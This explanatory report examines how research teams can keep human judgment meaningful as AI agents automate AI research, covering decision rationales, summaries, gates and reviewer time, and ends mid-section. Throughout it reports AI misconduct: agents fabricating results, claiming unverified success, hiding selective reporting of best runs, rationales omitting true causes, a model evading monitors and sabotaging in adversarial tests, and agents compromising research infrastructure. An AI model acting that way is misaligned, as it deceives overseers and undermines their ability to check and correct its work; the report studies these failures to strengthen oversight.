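# Research workflows that keep human judgment substantive as AI automates research

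## What human judgment in automated research consists of

AI agents are programs built on large language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In research, especially research on AI, they now write code, run experiments, analyse results and draft reports. People stay in charge of this work in the sense that they approve it. But their approval is useful only if they could have noticed that the work was wrong, and people mostly learn to notice errors by doing research themselves. A laboratory that delegates this work to agents can therefore keep all its approval steps while its researchers lose the ability to catch errors.

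Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) described how the operators of an automated system lose skill and awareness as the system takes on more, which leaves them least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same now happens to people who supervise AI agents. Proposals for keeping human judgment substantive in research include requiring written reasons for each decision, making agents wait for a person at certain points, having people repeat a sample of experiments, testing approvers' understanding, practicing without AI, and regularly changing who is in charge of a project. Which of these helps depends on what has gone wrong, so it is useful to look first at what a person judging research has to decide.

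### The decisions in a research thread

A research thread is a line of connected experiments and decisions pursuing one question, usually run by several AI agents over weeks. In an invented example, a team that trains language models wonders whether filtering near-duplicate documents out of the training data makes the models more accurate. Someone picks that question over others. The agents then choose the model size, how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates, the benchmark, and the number of repeat runs. They launch the runs, fix crashes, look at early results, and at some point stop. Accuracy has risen by two points, and the agents attribute the rise to the filter. Their explanation is a finding, meaning a conclusion from one or more experiments that someone may act on. The last step is sign-off, in which a named person approves the finding. Other teams then build the filter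 into their next training run.

The thread contains five decisions: what to study, how to test it, when to stop, what the result means, and whether to rely on it. The decision to stop is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the filter does nothing, and the agents try twelve versions, each with a one-in-twenty chance of showing a gain that looks significant by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one version appears to work is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A report on the winning version alone could be accurate in every sentence and still present a false finding. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that automate research, lists this kind of after-the-fact selection among the reasons a machine-written manuscript may contain no discovery.

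Agents take part in some of the five decisions more than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of its coding agents into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and reports that high-level planning remains a minimal fraction of what the agents write. According to OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Scientists outside the laboratories show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, forming ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% of sessions with its model Claude, against 7.1% of researchers' working time. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions, against 27.6% of working time, and 48.1% of sessions in the company's coding tool. So AI is already used most at the stage where people decide what a result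 means. Shares of text and sessions are also a poor guide to shares of decisions, because a decision that can undermine a study, such as the choice of benchmark, may take only one line.

Most research agents give people few chances to contribute. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 representative systems by the main way a person gives feedback. In seven, the person sets the question and then assesses the finished product. Four pause for comment between phases, four take comments on the research plan, and four let a person interrupt while the work is running. A team also can't count on agents to ask for feedback. When Emami and colleagues gave an agent a tool for asking its user questions and encouraged it to seek feedback, it asked only one question across ten complete research tasks and otherwise made assumptions. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked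 92 times and its score fell from 0.39 to 0.24. The agent received an automatic "continue" message instead of human answers, so the drop doesn't measure the value of real advice. The more useful result is that the agent rarely asked when it was only encouraged to, although this comes from one small model on ten tasks.

### Four conditions for substantive judgment

A person's judgment on a decision is substantive when the person knows what the agents did, has the skill and time to assess it, and can change the outcome.

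An organisation can truthfully report that a human reviewed a finding even when the reviewer did not know what it said, lacked the skill to assess it, or had no influence over what happened next. A group leader who approves a week's findings on Friday afternoon without opening them does not know what she is approving, even if she is the best scientist in the building and has full authority to reject them. A manager from another field may read every report to the end and have the authority to reject it, but be unable to tell a fair comparison from a rigged one. An engineer may notice that test questions have leaked into the training data and say so in a comment box, while the run continues and another department ships the result.

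Senior scientists have always put their names to work they had not checked line by line, but they relied on a colleague who had done the work, could assess it and would answer questions about it. The person who meets all the conditions need not be the most senior, as long as their view informs the decision. In a thread run by agents, there may be no such person. How fully each condition must be met also depends on the decision. To sign off the filter, a reviewer needs to know that there were twelve versions, but probably doesn't need to know how the agents fixed the crashes.

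It is often hard to find out what the agents did. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had published code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. These systems are public, and a company's internal tools may well keep better logs. A reviewer of the filter finding needs a record of what the program did, including the eleven versions that failed, and the code alone doesn't provide that.

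Emami and colleagues describe a complexity theorist who used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to plan and draft a paper from a result he had never found time to publish. Over eight rounds, the model produced the structure, prose and expanded proofs. The theorist noticed that relevant earlier work was missing and corrected a false assumption in a lemma. Emami and colleagues think that without his expertise, the same procedure would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper.

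Time for human review has become scarce even at AI laboratories. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as its model wrote more of the code. Systems that show people only a finished product let them change the outcome only by rejecting a finding, after the weeks and the computing budget have been used up.

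Some fields need less human judgment. In formal mathematics, a program called a proof assistant checks each step of a proof mechanically, which settles whether the proof holds. Ding and colleagues count such work among the clearest successes of automated discovery. People there only have to judge whether the theorem states what they meant and whether it matters. Experiments on AI models mostly have no such checker, so people still have to judge whether a benchmark score, though exact, supports the conclusion.

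### Why people want to keep it

The most common reason given for keeping human judgment in automated research is that people catch errors. Emami and colleagues observed in their own experiment that agents fabricate data and results when a task is demanding. They also cite a later check that found 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had passed all 51 papers, however, so people miss these errors too. Emami and colleagues also acknowledge broader evidence that people and AI together rarely outperform the better of the two alone, though they suspect that research incentives and the cost of human studies partly explain this. If catching errors were the only reason for human judgment, the case for it would weaken as agents improve.

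A second reason is that people need to be able to intervene. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which its training ran and restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. People can order a shutdown without understanding the research, but they need to know what was running and why to decide what can safely restart and under which controls. Being able to intervene matters more as agents become more capable, because failing to stop them does more harm.

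People also want someone to answer for the result. Emami and colleagues write that it is unclear who is responsible when automated research causes harm, and that the law on liability is still changing. Naming a responsible person gives the organisation someone to blame, but does little to improve the research if that person had no real chance of seeing the fault. In what follows, the owner of a thread is therefore the person who is answerable for it and able to redirect or stop it.

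The remaining reason to keep human judgment in research would apply even if AI agents were perfect. Many scientists regard human understanding as part of what science is for. On this view, a correct finding about training data is useful even if nobody can explain it, but the field has not learned anything until someone can. People who want a better model or a drug that works may not care about the explanation. Someone who values only reliable results should therefore drop human checks once machines check better, while someone who values understanding has a reason to keep people involved even if that slows the research.

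### Three ways judgment fails

Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, argue that current agent designs weaken the people who supervise them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their account combines several mechanisms that are better considered separately, because they produce three different failures and each needs its own remedy.

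One problem is losing track of the current work. An agent produces reasoning, plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and spreads them across components that change or disappear, so the person's understanding of the project becomes outdated. Human-factors researchers call this lost situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what the system is doing and what state things are in. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who became so distant from the code they reviewed that they struggled to find even simple faults. An expert can lose track within two weeks, and can recover by catching up. Better records and forced pauses help.

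A reviewer who meets all four conditions can still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to miss what it fails to flag. People also agree more readily with a machine's answer when they see it before forming their own. Repeated permission requests add to the problem because users stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code which passes its tests is correct. A clearer summary from the agent will not fix this and may make it worse. It might help to have reviewers commit to their own answer before seeing the agent's, or to plant known faults and check who finds them.

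The slowest failure is deskilling, in which people lose a skill because automation has removed the occasion to use it. It can go unnoticed for a long time because the work keeps arriving and looking good. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at the sessions where several teams helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. The company presents this as removing a bottleneck, which it no doubt does, but the sessions also gave people an occasion to examine closely how experiments fail. Junior researchers may never acquire the skill at all. People need practice to regain the ability to assess the work, however much documentation they have.

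Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that agents weaken their overseers. Their evidence comes mostly from older automation, studies of chatbot users and developers' own reports. It supports the first two failures well but is thinner for lasting loss of research skill, where direct measurements are few and recent. They also raise the plausible possibility of a loop in which developers train new models on the feedback of tired overseers, so that careless approvals shape the next generation of agents. Their remedies correspond to the three failures: interfaces that restore awareness, deliberate friction at important choices, and staff rotation and training to preserve skill.

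### How much work each person now answers for

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs and how well people oversee it. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the company uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. AL4 accounted for 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, carrying a Reuters report, gives the earlier figure as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (collaboration under close human direction) or above, and none had reached AL5.

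That definition depends heavily on the word "supervises". About 30,000 agents were at work at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Of the activity records that its after-the-fact monitoring flags, roughly 100,000 a week go to further automated review and about 50 reach a person, according to Mint. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour and does not test whether findings are true, so the figures are weak evidence about scientific review, but they give an idea of how thinly human attention is already spread.

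OpenAI compares how long its agents run with how long its research staff work. Until June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked, but by mid-August they ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. An hour of agent time does not necessarily equal an hour of a person's work. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People were still steering, but it is impossible to tell from a count of interventions whether they understood the rest of the task.

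Newer evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion, published on 5 November, that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR thought most useful. METR also found that researchers use the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. This seems slightly at odds with the 26%, but both can be true if the work Claude leads is seldom the work that matters most.

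No laboratory has published how many human hours it spends checking findings, so the calculations from here on use a hypothetical team of ten researchers. Their agents finish 200 experiments a week, which yield 20 findings, and the team sets aside 40 human hours a week for checking, a tenth of its working time. At OpenAI's August ratio, ten people would have 155 agent-workdays a week, or about six hours of agent time per experiment, so 200 experiments a week is plausible.

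If the team divides its 40 hours among the experiments, each gets 12 minutes. That is enough time to read a summary and look at a chart, but not to discover that eleven versions of the filter failed, unless someone points this out. If the team divides the hours among the findings instead, each gets two hours, in which a competent person could read the main code, question the comparison and perhaps rerun one small piece. The team cannot do both, and either plan uses all 40 hours, leaving no time to practise skills or take over an unfamiliar thread. If the agents double their output and the team's hours stay the same, each experiment gets six minutes or each finding gets one hour.

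## AI-written rationales and decision summaries

A reviewer with 12 minutes per experiment can't reconstruct what the agents did, but the agents can write it down as they go. In the simplest design for keeping people informed, agents record a rationale for each important research decision, explaining why they made it and which options they rejected. A model condenses these records into a summary, and a researcher reads the summary, asks questions and decides what happens next. This takes little human time and helps people keep track of the current work. Its weakness is that the reviewer relies mostly on the agents' own account of their work.

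### What goes into a record

Before launching a run, the agent writes down what it has decided to do, which alternatives it rejected, the evidence for its choice, the result it expects and what would change its mind. Suppose that in the invented filter thread the agents want to follow up the version that raised accuracy by two points. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
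| Decision | Test the winning filter on a larger model, with five new seeds |
| Rejected option | Repeat the small-model test with new seeds (a result on a larger model matters more for the next training run) |
| Evidence | Runs 1–12 on the small model; run 7 gained 2.0 points |
| Expected result | A mean gain of at least 1.0 point over unfiltered data |
| What would change the plan | Drop the claim if the mean gain is below 0.5 points |

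A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so repeating a run with new seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance. The software that allots computing time saves the record where the agent can't edit it, notes the time, and only then starts the runs. Afterwards, the agent adds what happened and any departure from the plan. When a person next has to make a decision, often at a gate where the agents wait, a model summarizes the new records in a page or less. The researcher reads the summary, opens the links that matter, questions the agent, and writes down the decision and their own reason for it. Agents shouldn't keep such records for every crash they fix, because that would make important decisions, such as the choice of benchmark, hard to find.

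The evidence links need to lead to a particular run. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that AI agents had written. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. A test that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers. Numbers can be misplaced without any intent to fabricate. As *Beyond the Text* (2026) points out, agents keep revising their manuscripts, code and settings, and these can stop matching.

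Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that compares the words around each number with the agent's result files. Of the 85 claims the program certified, human annotators could trace 78 to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. A missing certificate is therefore a reason for a person to check the claim, but only weak evidence that anything is wrong. An AI model given the same task accepted more of the sound claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

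Agents' claims of success also need an outside check. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Claimed and verified success matched only after the developers built verification into the system instead of relying on instructions in the prompt.

### Why the prediction comes before the run

A prediction can turn out wrong, whereas an explanation written afterwards only has to fit a result the agent has already seen. Suppose a working filter gains at least one point in 80% of tests, and a useless one does so by luck in 10%. If the agents name one version in advance and it gains at least one point, that result is eight times as likely with a working filter as with a useless one (0.80 / 0.10).

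Suppose instead that they try twelve versions first and then explain why the winner was bound to win. The chance of a lucky winner grows with each version tried, as in the earlier calculation, so at least one of the twelve will win about 72% of the time even if every filter is useless. A winner is then at most 1.4 times as likely if the filters work as if they don't (1 / 0.72), so the reviewer learns almost nothing from seeing one, however convincing the explanation.

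An early prediction also settles what counts as failure before anyone has a result to defend. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule in its tool for testing research claims by experiment. The tool returns "inconclusive" for any behaviour that no criterion registered beforehand decides. The predictions also form a track record. After fifty, the owner of a thread knows how often the agents' expectations hold and in which kind of experiment they don't.

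Agents can defeat the rule by writing many predictions and reporting the one that came true. The summary therefore has to report how many predictions and attempts the agent made, along with the successes. Early in a thread, the agent may have no basis for a prediction, and a forced guess adds nothing. It should then be free to enter "no expectation", but whatever it finds is an idea to test and can't yet go to sign-off.

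### Rationales that omit the real reason

An agent may write a sensible reason for a choice that something else determined. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested how often this happens with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using a method from Anthropic researchers' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the experimenter can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

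In the Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When a model had been trained to exploit the hints for reward, the rate stayed below 2%. Young found a rate of 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. These percentages depend heavily on the method, so neither experiment justifies a claim such as "rationales are 70% honest". Classifying Young's cases a second way gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1's rate in Young's experiment was 74.8%, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

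Two comparisons within Young's data are more useful for research. The first is between the models' working notes and their final answers. By a rough keyword count, the working notes mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answers in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A rationale that an agent writes for its supervisor is more like a final answer than working notes, so it may well leave out information that the notes contain. However, the models were asked only to pick an answer, not to explain it. An agent that has to fill in a form about its reasons might mention more.

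Models mentioned a hint least often (35.5%) when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and next least often (53.9%) when it was an expert's opinion. Agents in a long research thread are constantly under both influences, because they can see their own earlier conclusions and often know which result the owner hopes for.

More capable models won't necessarily write more revealing rationales. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Most of this evidence comes from adversarial tests.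 OpenAI also found that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. These findings don't show that Astra writes misleading rationales in ordinary research, but they give little reason to rely on its rationales.

Direct evidence from research tasks is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which evaluators read the raw model output and all the code the agents committed, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments behind the final papers. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Subagents misreported results five times, but the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check their work, caught it each time. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a less reassuring case, InnovationEval, in which agents did many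 near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts showed that they knew they were doing this.

The InnovationEval case is a good argument for keeping the full transcripts, which cost almost nothing to store, even if people rarely open them. A team can also borrow the method used in the hint experiments. If an agent writes that it chose a benchmark for its low noise, someone can give fresh copies of the agent the same decision with different noise figures. If the choice never changes, the noise probably wasn't the reason. The test takes a person a few minutes, so it suits the one or two decisions on which a finding depends.

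### Summaries that claim too much

Even when a record is accurate, a model that summarizes it can omit the limits of its findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to check for three changes: a result about a specific group becoming a general statement, the past tense becoming the present, and a description becoming a recommendation. In the filter thread, these changes would turn "the filter raised accuracy by two points in a small model on one benchmark" into "removing near-duplicates improves accuracy", and then into "teams should remove near-duplicates".

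DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26–73% of cases. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a plain request. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the problem isn't inherent in the technology. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader conclusions were true, only whether the source had gone that far.

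The newest of those models date from early 2025. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared five frontier models with human summarisers and found that the humans still wrote better summaries. The gap was larger when the comparison used newly written human summaries, which the models could not have seen in training. However, AI models did much of the judging, and the test covered summarisation in general.

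*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested current models on a question that bears on the first decision in a research thread, what to study. It took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers, hid those papers from the models, and asked whether anyone had studied the questions before. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly answered "no" for 98% of the questions. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%. Most of the rest acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having done most of it. All six leading systems showed a gap between their yes-or-no answers and their ordinary ones, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Across 22 models, the more capable ones gave more accurate yes-or-no answers and had larger gaps.

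The ordinary answers also exaggerated what earlier papers had established. They claimed 43 times that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models had to check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. So the models could assess the papers correctly, but their prose didn't reflect those assessments.

Zyskind's remedy was to replace the model's own write-up with a fixed template that opens with the verdict. Zyskind asked for the verdict in a separate session, had the model check each cited paper, and put the results into the template. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Telling a model to state its verdict first helped much less. When all six systems had the same papers, that instruction raised the share from 52% to 63%, while the template raised it to 92%. The readers in this study were other AI models,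 and the corrected answers had mixed effects on them, so it is unclear how much the template would help a person. Still, it is easy to copy. A decision summary could begin with fields that software fills from the records (prediction met or not, number of attempts, number of seeds), with the model's prose only below them.

### Two summaries of one failed experiment

Suppose the agents run the experiment in the record above. The five gains are −0.9, −0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1 points, a mean of 0.2. A poor summary might read:

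> The filter continues to show promise at larger scale, with gains of up to 1.1 points. Results varied between seeds, which suggests that the threshold needs further tuning. We recommend a follow-up study.

The figure in it is correct, and a busy reader would probably approve the follow-up. But it is the best of five, the mean is missing, and nothing in the text reveals that the agents had promised to drop the claim. A better summary of the same runs:

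> We predicted a mean gain of at least 1.0 point over five seeds but observed 0.2 (runs 13–17: −0.9, −0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1). We are therefore dropping the claim that this filter helps, following the rule we set beforehand. Five runs are too few to rule out a gain of one point. The earlier two-point gain came from the best of twelve versions. We changed the seeds and the model size together, so we can't tell whether that gain was luck or occurs only in small models. Repeating the small-model test with new seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

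This takes about twenty seconds longer to read. It also leads the reviewer back to the rejected option in the record, which was to repeat the small-model test first, and the reviewer can now see that the agents had a poor reason for skipping it. But the summary contains this point only because the agents noticed that they had changed two things at once. If they hadn't noticed, the summary could follow every rule above and still omit the point, and the reviewer would need to know enough about experiments to ask about it.

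### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Giving reviewers more explanation can make them worse at spotting mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people solve three kinds of task with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

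*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes an exception. Participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the proposed route much easier than solving the maze alone. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and an explanation helps only if it reduces that effort.

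For a research summary, this favours material that helps readers test the claim over material that makes it sound reasonable. The five separate gains in the better summary let a reviewer see in seconds that the effect is mostly noise. A paragraph on why duplicates ought to harm training would take longer to read and give the reviewer nothing to check. Length also matters. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) cites an experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which people found errors in an AI's reasoning most accurately with explanations of medium length. All of these experiments used tasks far simpler than judging a research finding.

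How much readers do with the material may matter more than its wording. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had 30 university students take notes on three short video lectures about language models. Each student used three versions of a note-taking tool. One produced finished, structured notes every minute or two. Another briefly summarized each passage, about every 15 seconds, and students could drag these summaries into their own notes and rearrange them. The third provided only a transcript.

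Students averaged 13.88 on a closed-book test after working with the brief summaries and 10.28 after working with the finished notes. Scores with the transcript fell in between. The brief summaries still led to higher scores than the finished notes when students could revise their answers with their notes open (15.29 against 12.12), although the finished notes were the most complete. Students had changed 40% of the brief summaries they used, but only 8% of the points they took from the finished notes. They still preferred the tool that wrote the notes for them.

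Only part of this applies to research. The students heard a lecture they couldn't replay, while a reviewer can read a record at any speed. Chen and colleagues had checked the AI's notes for accuracy, so the experiment measured how well people understood correct material, not whether they could find mistakes. The brief summaries also arrived faster than the finished notes, which may account for some of the difference. The students were tested minutes after the lecture, whereas an owner has to remember a thread for weeks.

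People on a research team would plausibly also understand more if they assembled the account themselves from short, accurate pieces. The team could try this by having the agents fill in the fields and supply the individual results while the owner writes the two or three sentences of conclusion. This takes perhaps five minutes per finding and shows whether the owner can state the result, though a proper test of understanding needs more. The students' preferences suggest that owners will be tempted to let the agents write the conclusion as well.

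### Surveying many papers at once

Summaries of single findings don't reveal a fault that all the findings share. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a set of linked charts for looking at a research system's whole output. It demonstrates them on the first 103 papers from FARS, a system that wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours, starting in February 2026. The charts show the distribution of review scores, which weaknesses reviews mention and which occur together, how weaknesses and topics change over time, and how fields differ. The last chart plots each paper's novelty against its review score to suggest which papers a person should read.

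The survey found patterns that no single paper could show. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons, missing related work and insufficient statistics. Some weaknesses became rarer over the course of FARS, but narrow evaluation (testing on a single task, dataset or domain) became more common. For the example team, a chart like this could show that half of the month's threads rely on the same flawed benchmark, which would be more useful than another careful reading of one report.

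The charts depend on scores from an automated reviewer, which limits their reliability. About three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the scores barely distinguish most of them. Ding and colleagues describe audits that found automated reviewers inflate the scores of AI-written papers and give shallow praise. The novelty measure is even cruder because it rewards papers whose keywords are rare among the 103. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and reviews may compound, and that no domain experts have formally evaluated the tool. For now, the tool can help a team decide which papers to look at first, but the team should also open a few that it ranks low.

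### The cost in reading time

The example team runs 200 experiments a week. If each record is 500 words long and people read 200 words a minute, reading them all takes more than eight hours, not counting time to open links or think about the results. Summaries of the 20 findings take much less time. A reviewer might spend two minutes reading each one, eight minutes following two links and questioning the agent, and five minutes writing the conclusion. At 15 minutes per finding, that is five hours a week, an eighth of the team's 40 hours for checking. These figures are assumptions, and a tired reviewer will cut the time for links and questions first.

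Readers can't tell what a summary omits by reading the summary alone. The team should therefore spend another hour a week comparing two randomly chosen summaries with the complete records and transcripts behind them. If the agents can predict which summaries people will check, the team learns little about the others from the comparison.

By spending six hours a week, the owner can know what the agents tried, what they expected and what they gave up, and a successor can look this up a year later. The records don't preserve much of what researchers learn by running experiments themselves, such as how a training curve looks shortly before a run fails, or which results are too good to be true.

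## Decision gates at set stages of the research

A decision gate stops automated work until a person decides whether and how it continues. Records alone don't ensure this review, because agents can document a bad plan thoroughly and carry it out before the thread's owner has read it. Gates slow the work more than records do, since the agents have to wait, but they let a person change an experiment before it has used up its computing budget.

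### What a gate needs

Suppose the agents in the filter thread ask to test the winning filter on a larger model. A gate at this point needs a trigger, a package of evidence, criteria, a person to decide, a set of possible outcomes, and a rule for what happens if nobody answers.

The trigger is the event that stops the work, such as a request for more than a set amount of computing time. The software that allots computing time should enforce it, because agents that are only instructed to stop may carry on. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, tested this kind of instruction in a system for writing scientific papers. They told two OpenAI models to cite only the papers supplied and to leave a marked gap where none supported the text. When the user insisted that the journal's editor would not accept gaps, GPT-4o-mini broke the rule for 26 of 36 unsupported topics and GPT-5.2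 for 2 of 24. Newer models may well resist such pressure better, but a computing limit enforced by software works even if they don't.

The evidence package is the agents' record and summary, which the decider compares with criteria fixed before any result existed. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that study robot navigation with criteria fixed in this way. One experiment improved the score by 2.6 points, but the agents recorded the hypothesis as false because they had set the threshold at 3.

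One named person, with a named deputy, should make the decision at each gate. If a whole team is responsible, each member can assume someone else has checked the request. The person deciding needs at least three options: go, revise and stop. A decision to revise should specify what has to change, and the revised request should return to the same gate. All three options should take about the same effort. If approving takes one click and stopping takes a meeting, people will approve requests they have doubts about.

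Each gate needs a rule for what the agents do if the reviewer is away and doesn't answer. They can wait, drop the request, ask the deputy, or go ahead after a deadline. Going ahead is reasonable for a run that uses little compute and that nobody else relies on. For anything more serious, going ahead treats a missing answer as approval, so the log should at least record "no answer" separately from "go".

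### Before the cost, after the result, or by exception

A team can put a gate before an expensive or irreversible step. The reviewer then decides before seeing the result, so a welcome answer can't lead them to approve a weak method. The gate is worth having if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. Suppose a test costs $20,000, and one request in ten has a flaw that the reviewer would catch. The gate then saves about $2,000 per request, which pays for an hour of reading. On a $50 run it would save only $5. However, the reviewer has to foresee what could go wrong, which takes more experience than spotting it afterwards.

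A gate after the results gives the reviewer more evidence. The reviewer can catch a wrong interpretation and keep a false finding from spreading to other teams, but by then the budget is spent, and people are reluctant to throw away weeks of work.

Gates triggered only by exceptions take the least human time. The agents keep working unless something triggers a preset check, such as a missed prediction, a changed benchmark or an overspent budget. These checks catch only the faults someone anticipated, so a finding that is wrong but looks ordinary passes without review. The team also shouldn't rely on the agents to report exceptions, because the agent in Emami and colleagues' experiment seldom asked for feedback.

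### Where existing systems stop

Agent Laboratory, a system that takes a research idea through literature review, experiments and a written report, has a co-pilot mode that stops after every phase so that a person can accept the work or send it back with notes. This is easy to understand and keeps the person in regular contact with the project. But routine phases take as much of the person's attention as risky ones, and a phase can contain many decisions that the person sees only after they are made.

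Paper Pilot has eight gates between idea and manuscript: scope, literature, method, evidence, claims, disagreements with the AI reviewer, each section, and final release. For each gate, Jha and colleagues specify what the manuscript's owner decides, what rules out approval, and what goes into the log. For instance, a number that nobody can trace to a result rules out approval at the evidence gate. AI reviewers may advise but can't approve. The paper's benchmarks tested how well models follow the drafting rules, not how owners decide or how much work the gates make for them. In the log that Jha and colleagues kept while writing their own paper, the owner's recorded input for the related-work section is a command to continue, so a later reader can't tell how carefully the owner read the draft.

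*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) puts the main gate where a claim enters the manuscript. Agents may run whatever the research question allows, but they can't present a claim as a result until it passes this gate. A person writes a file listing the evidence that this type of claim requires, and software checks whether the evidence is there. People decide how broad a claim may be, whether the research direction changes, and how to resolve a blocked claim. If a human decision is missing, the system records this as an obstacle and keeps the claim out of the manuscript.

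When Xia and Wang used ResearchLoop to write their own report, the evidence gate blocked every claim in the first three versions that the system improves research, because no controlled experiment existed yet. They later ran one with a single open-weight model on 16 analysis tasks, three times each. Removing the gate raised the share of unsupported claims by 5.4 percentage points. However, an earlier experiment with 225 runs had found no effect of the gate, and the full system's advantage over ordinary prompting narrowly missed statistical significance in a task-by-task comparison (p = 0.08). A claim also counted as supported if it cited an existing file or figure, even if the contents did not back it up. Xia and Wang warn that evidence gates can become paperwork.

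HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) automates studies that look for causes in existing survey data. In the March version (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *HLER*), a person chose the research question at the start and decided on publication at the end. The June version added a gate between these two decisions for the identification strategy, the method a study uses to separate cause from coincidence. The person approves the question and the strategy before seeing the final estimates, much as scientists who preregister a study commit to a method in advance.

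Some faults don't need a decision gate. In the March experiment, Zhu and Wang compared research questions from a model that first received an inventory and statistical profile of the dataset with questions from a model that received only the dataset's name and general subject. In the first group, 87% of the questions were feasible, compared with 41% in the second. The most common fault in the second group was a variable the dataset did not contain. Software can check for that before a person sees the question, leaving the person to judge whether the question is worth asking.

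### A gate answered by a stored model of a researcher

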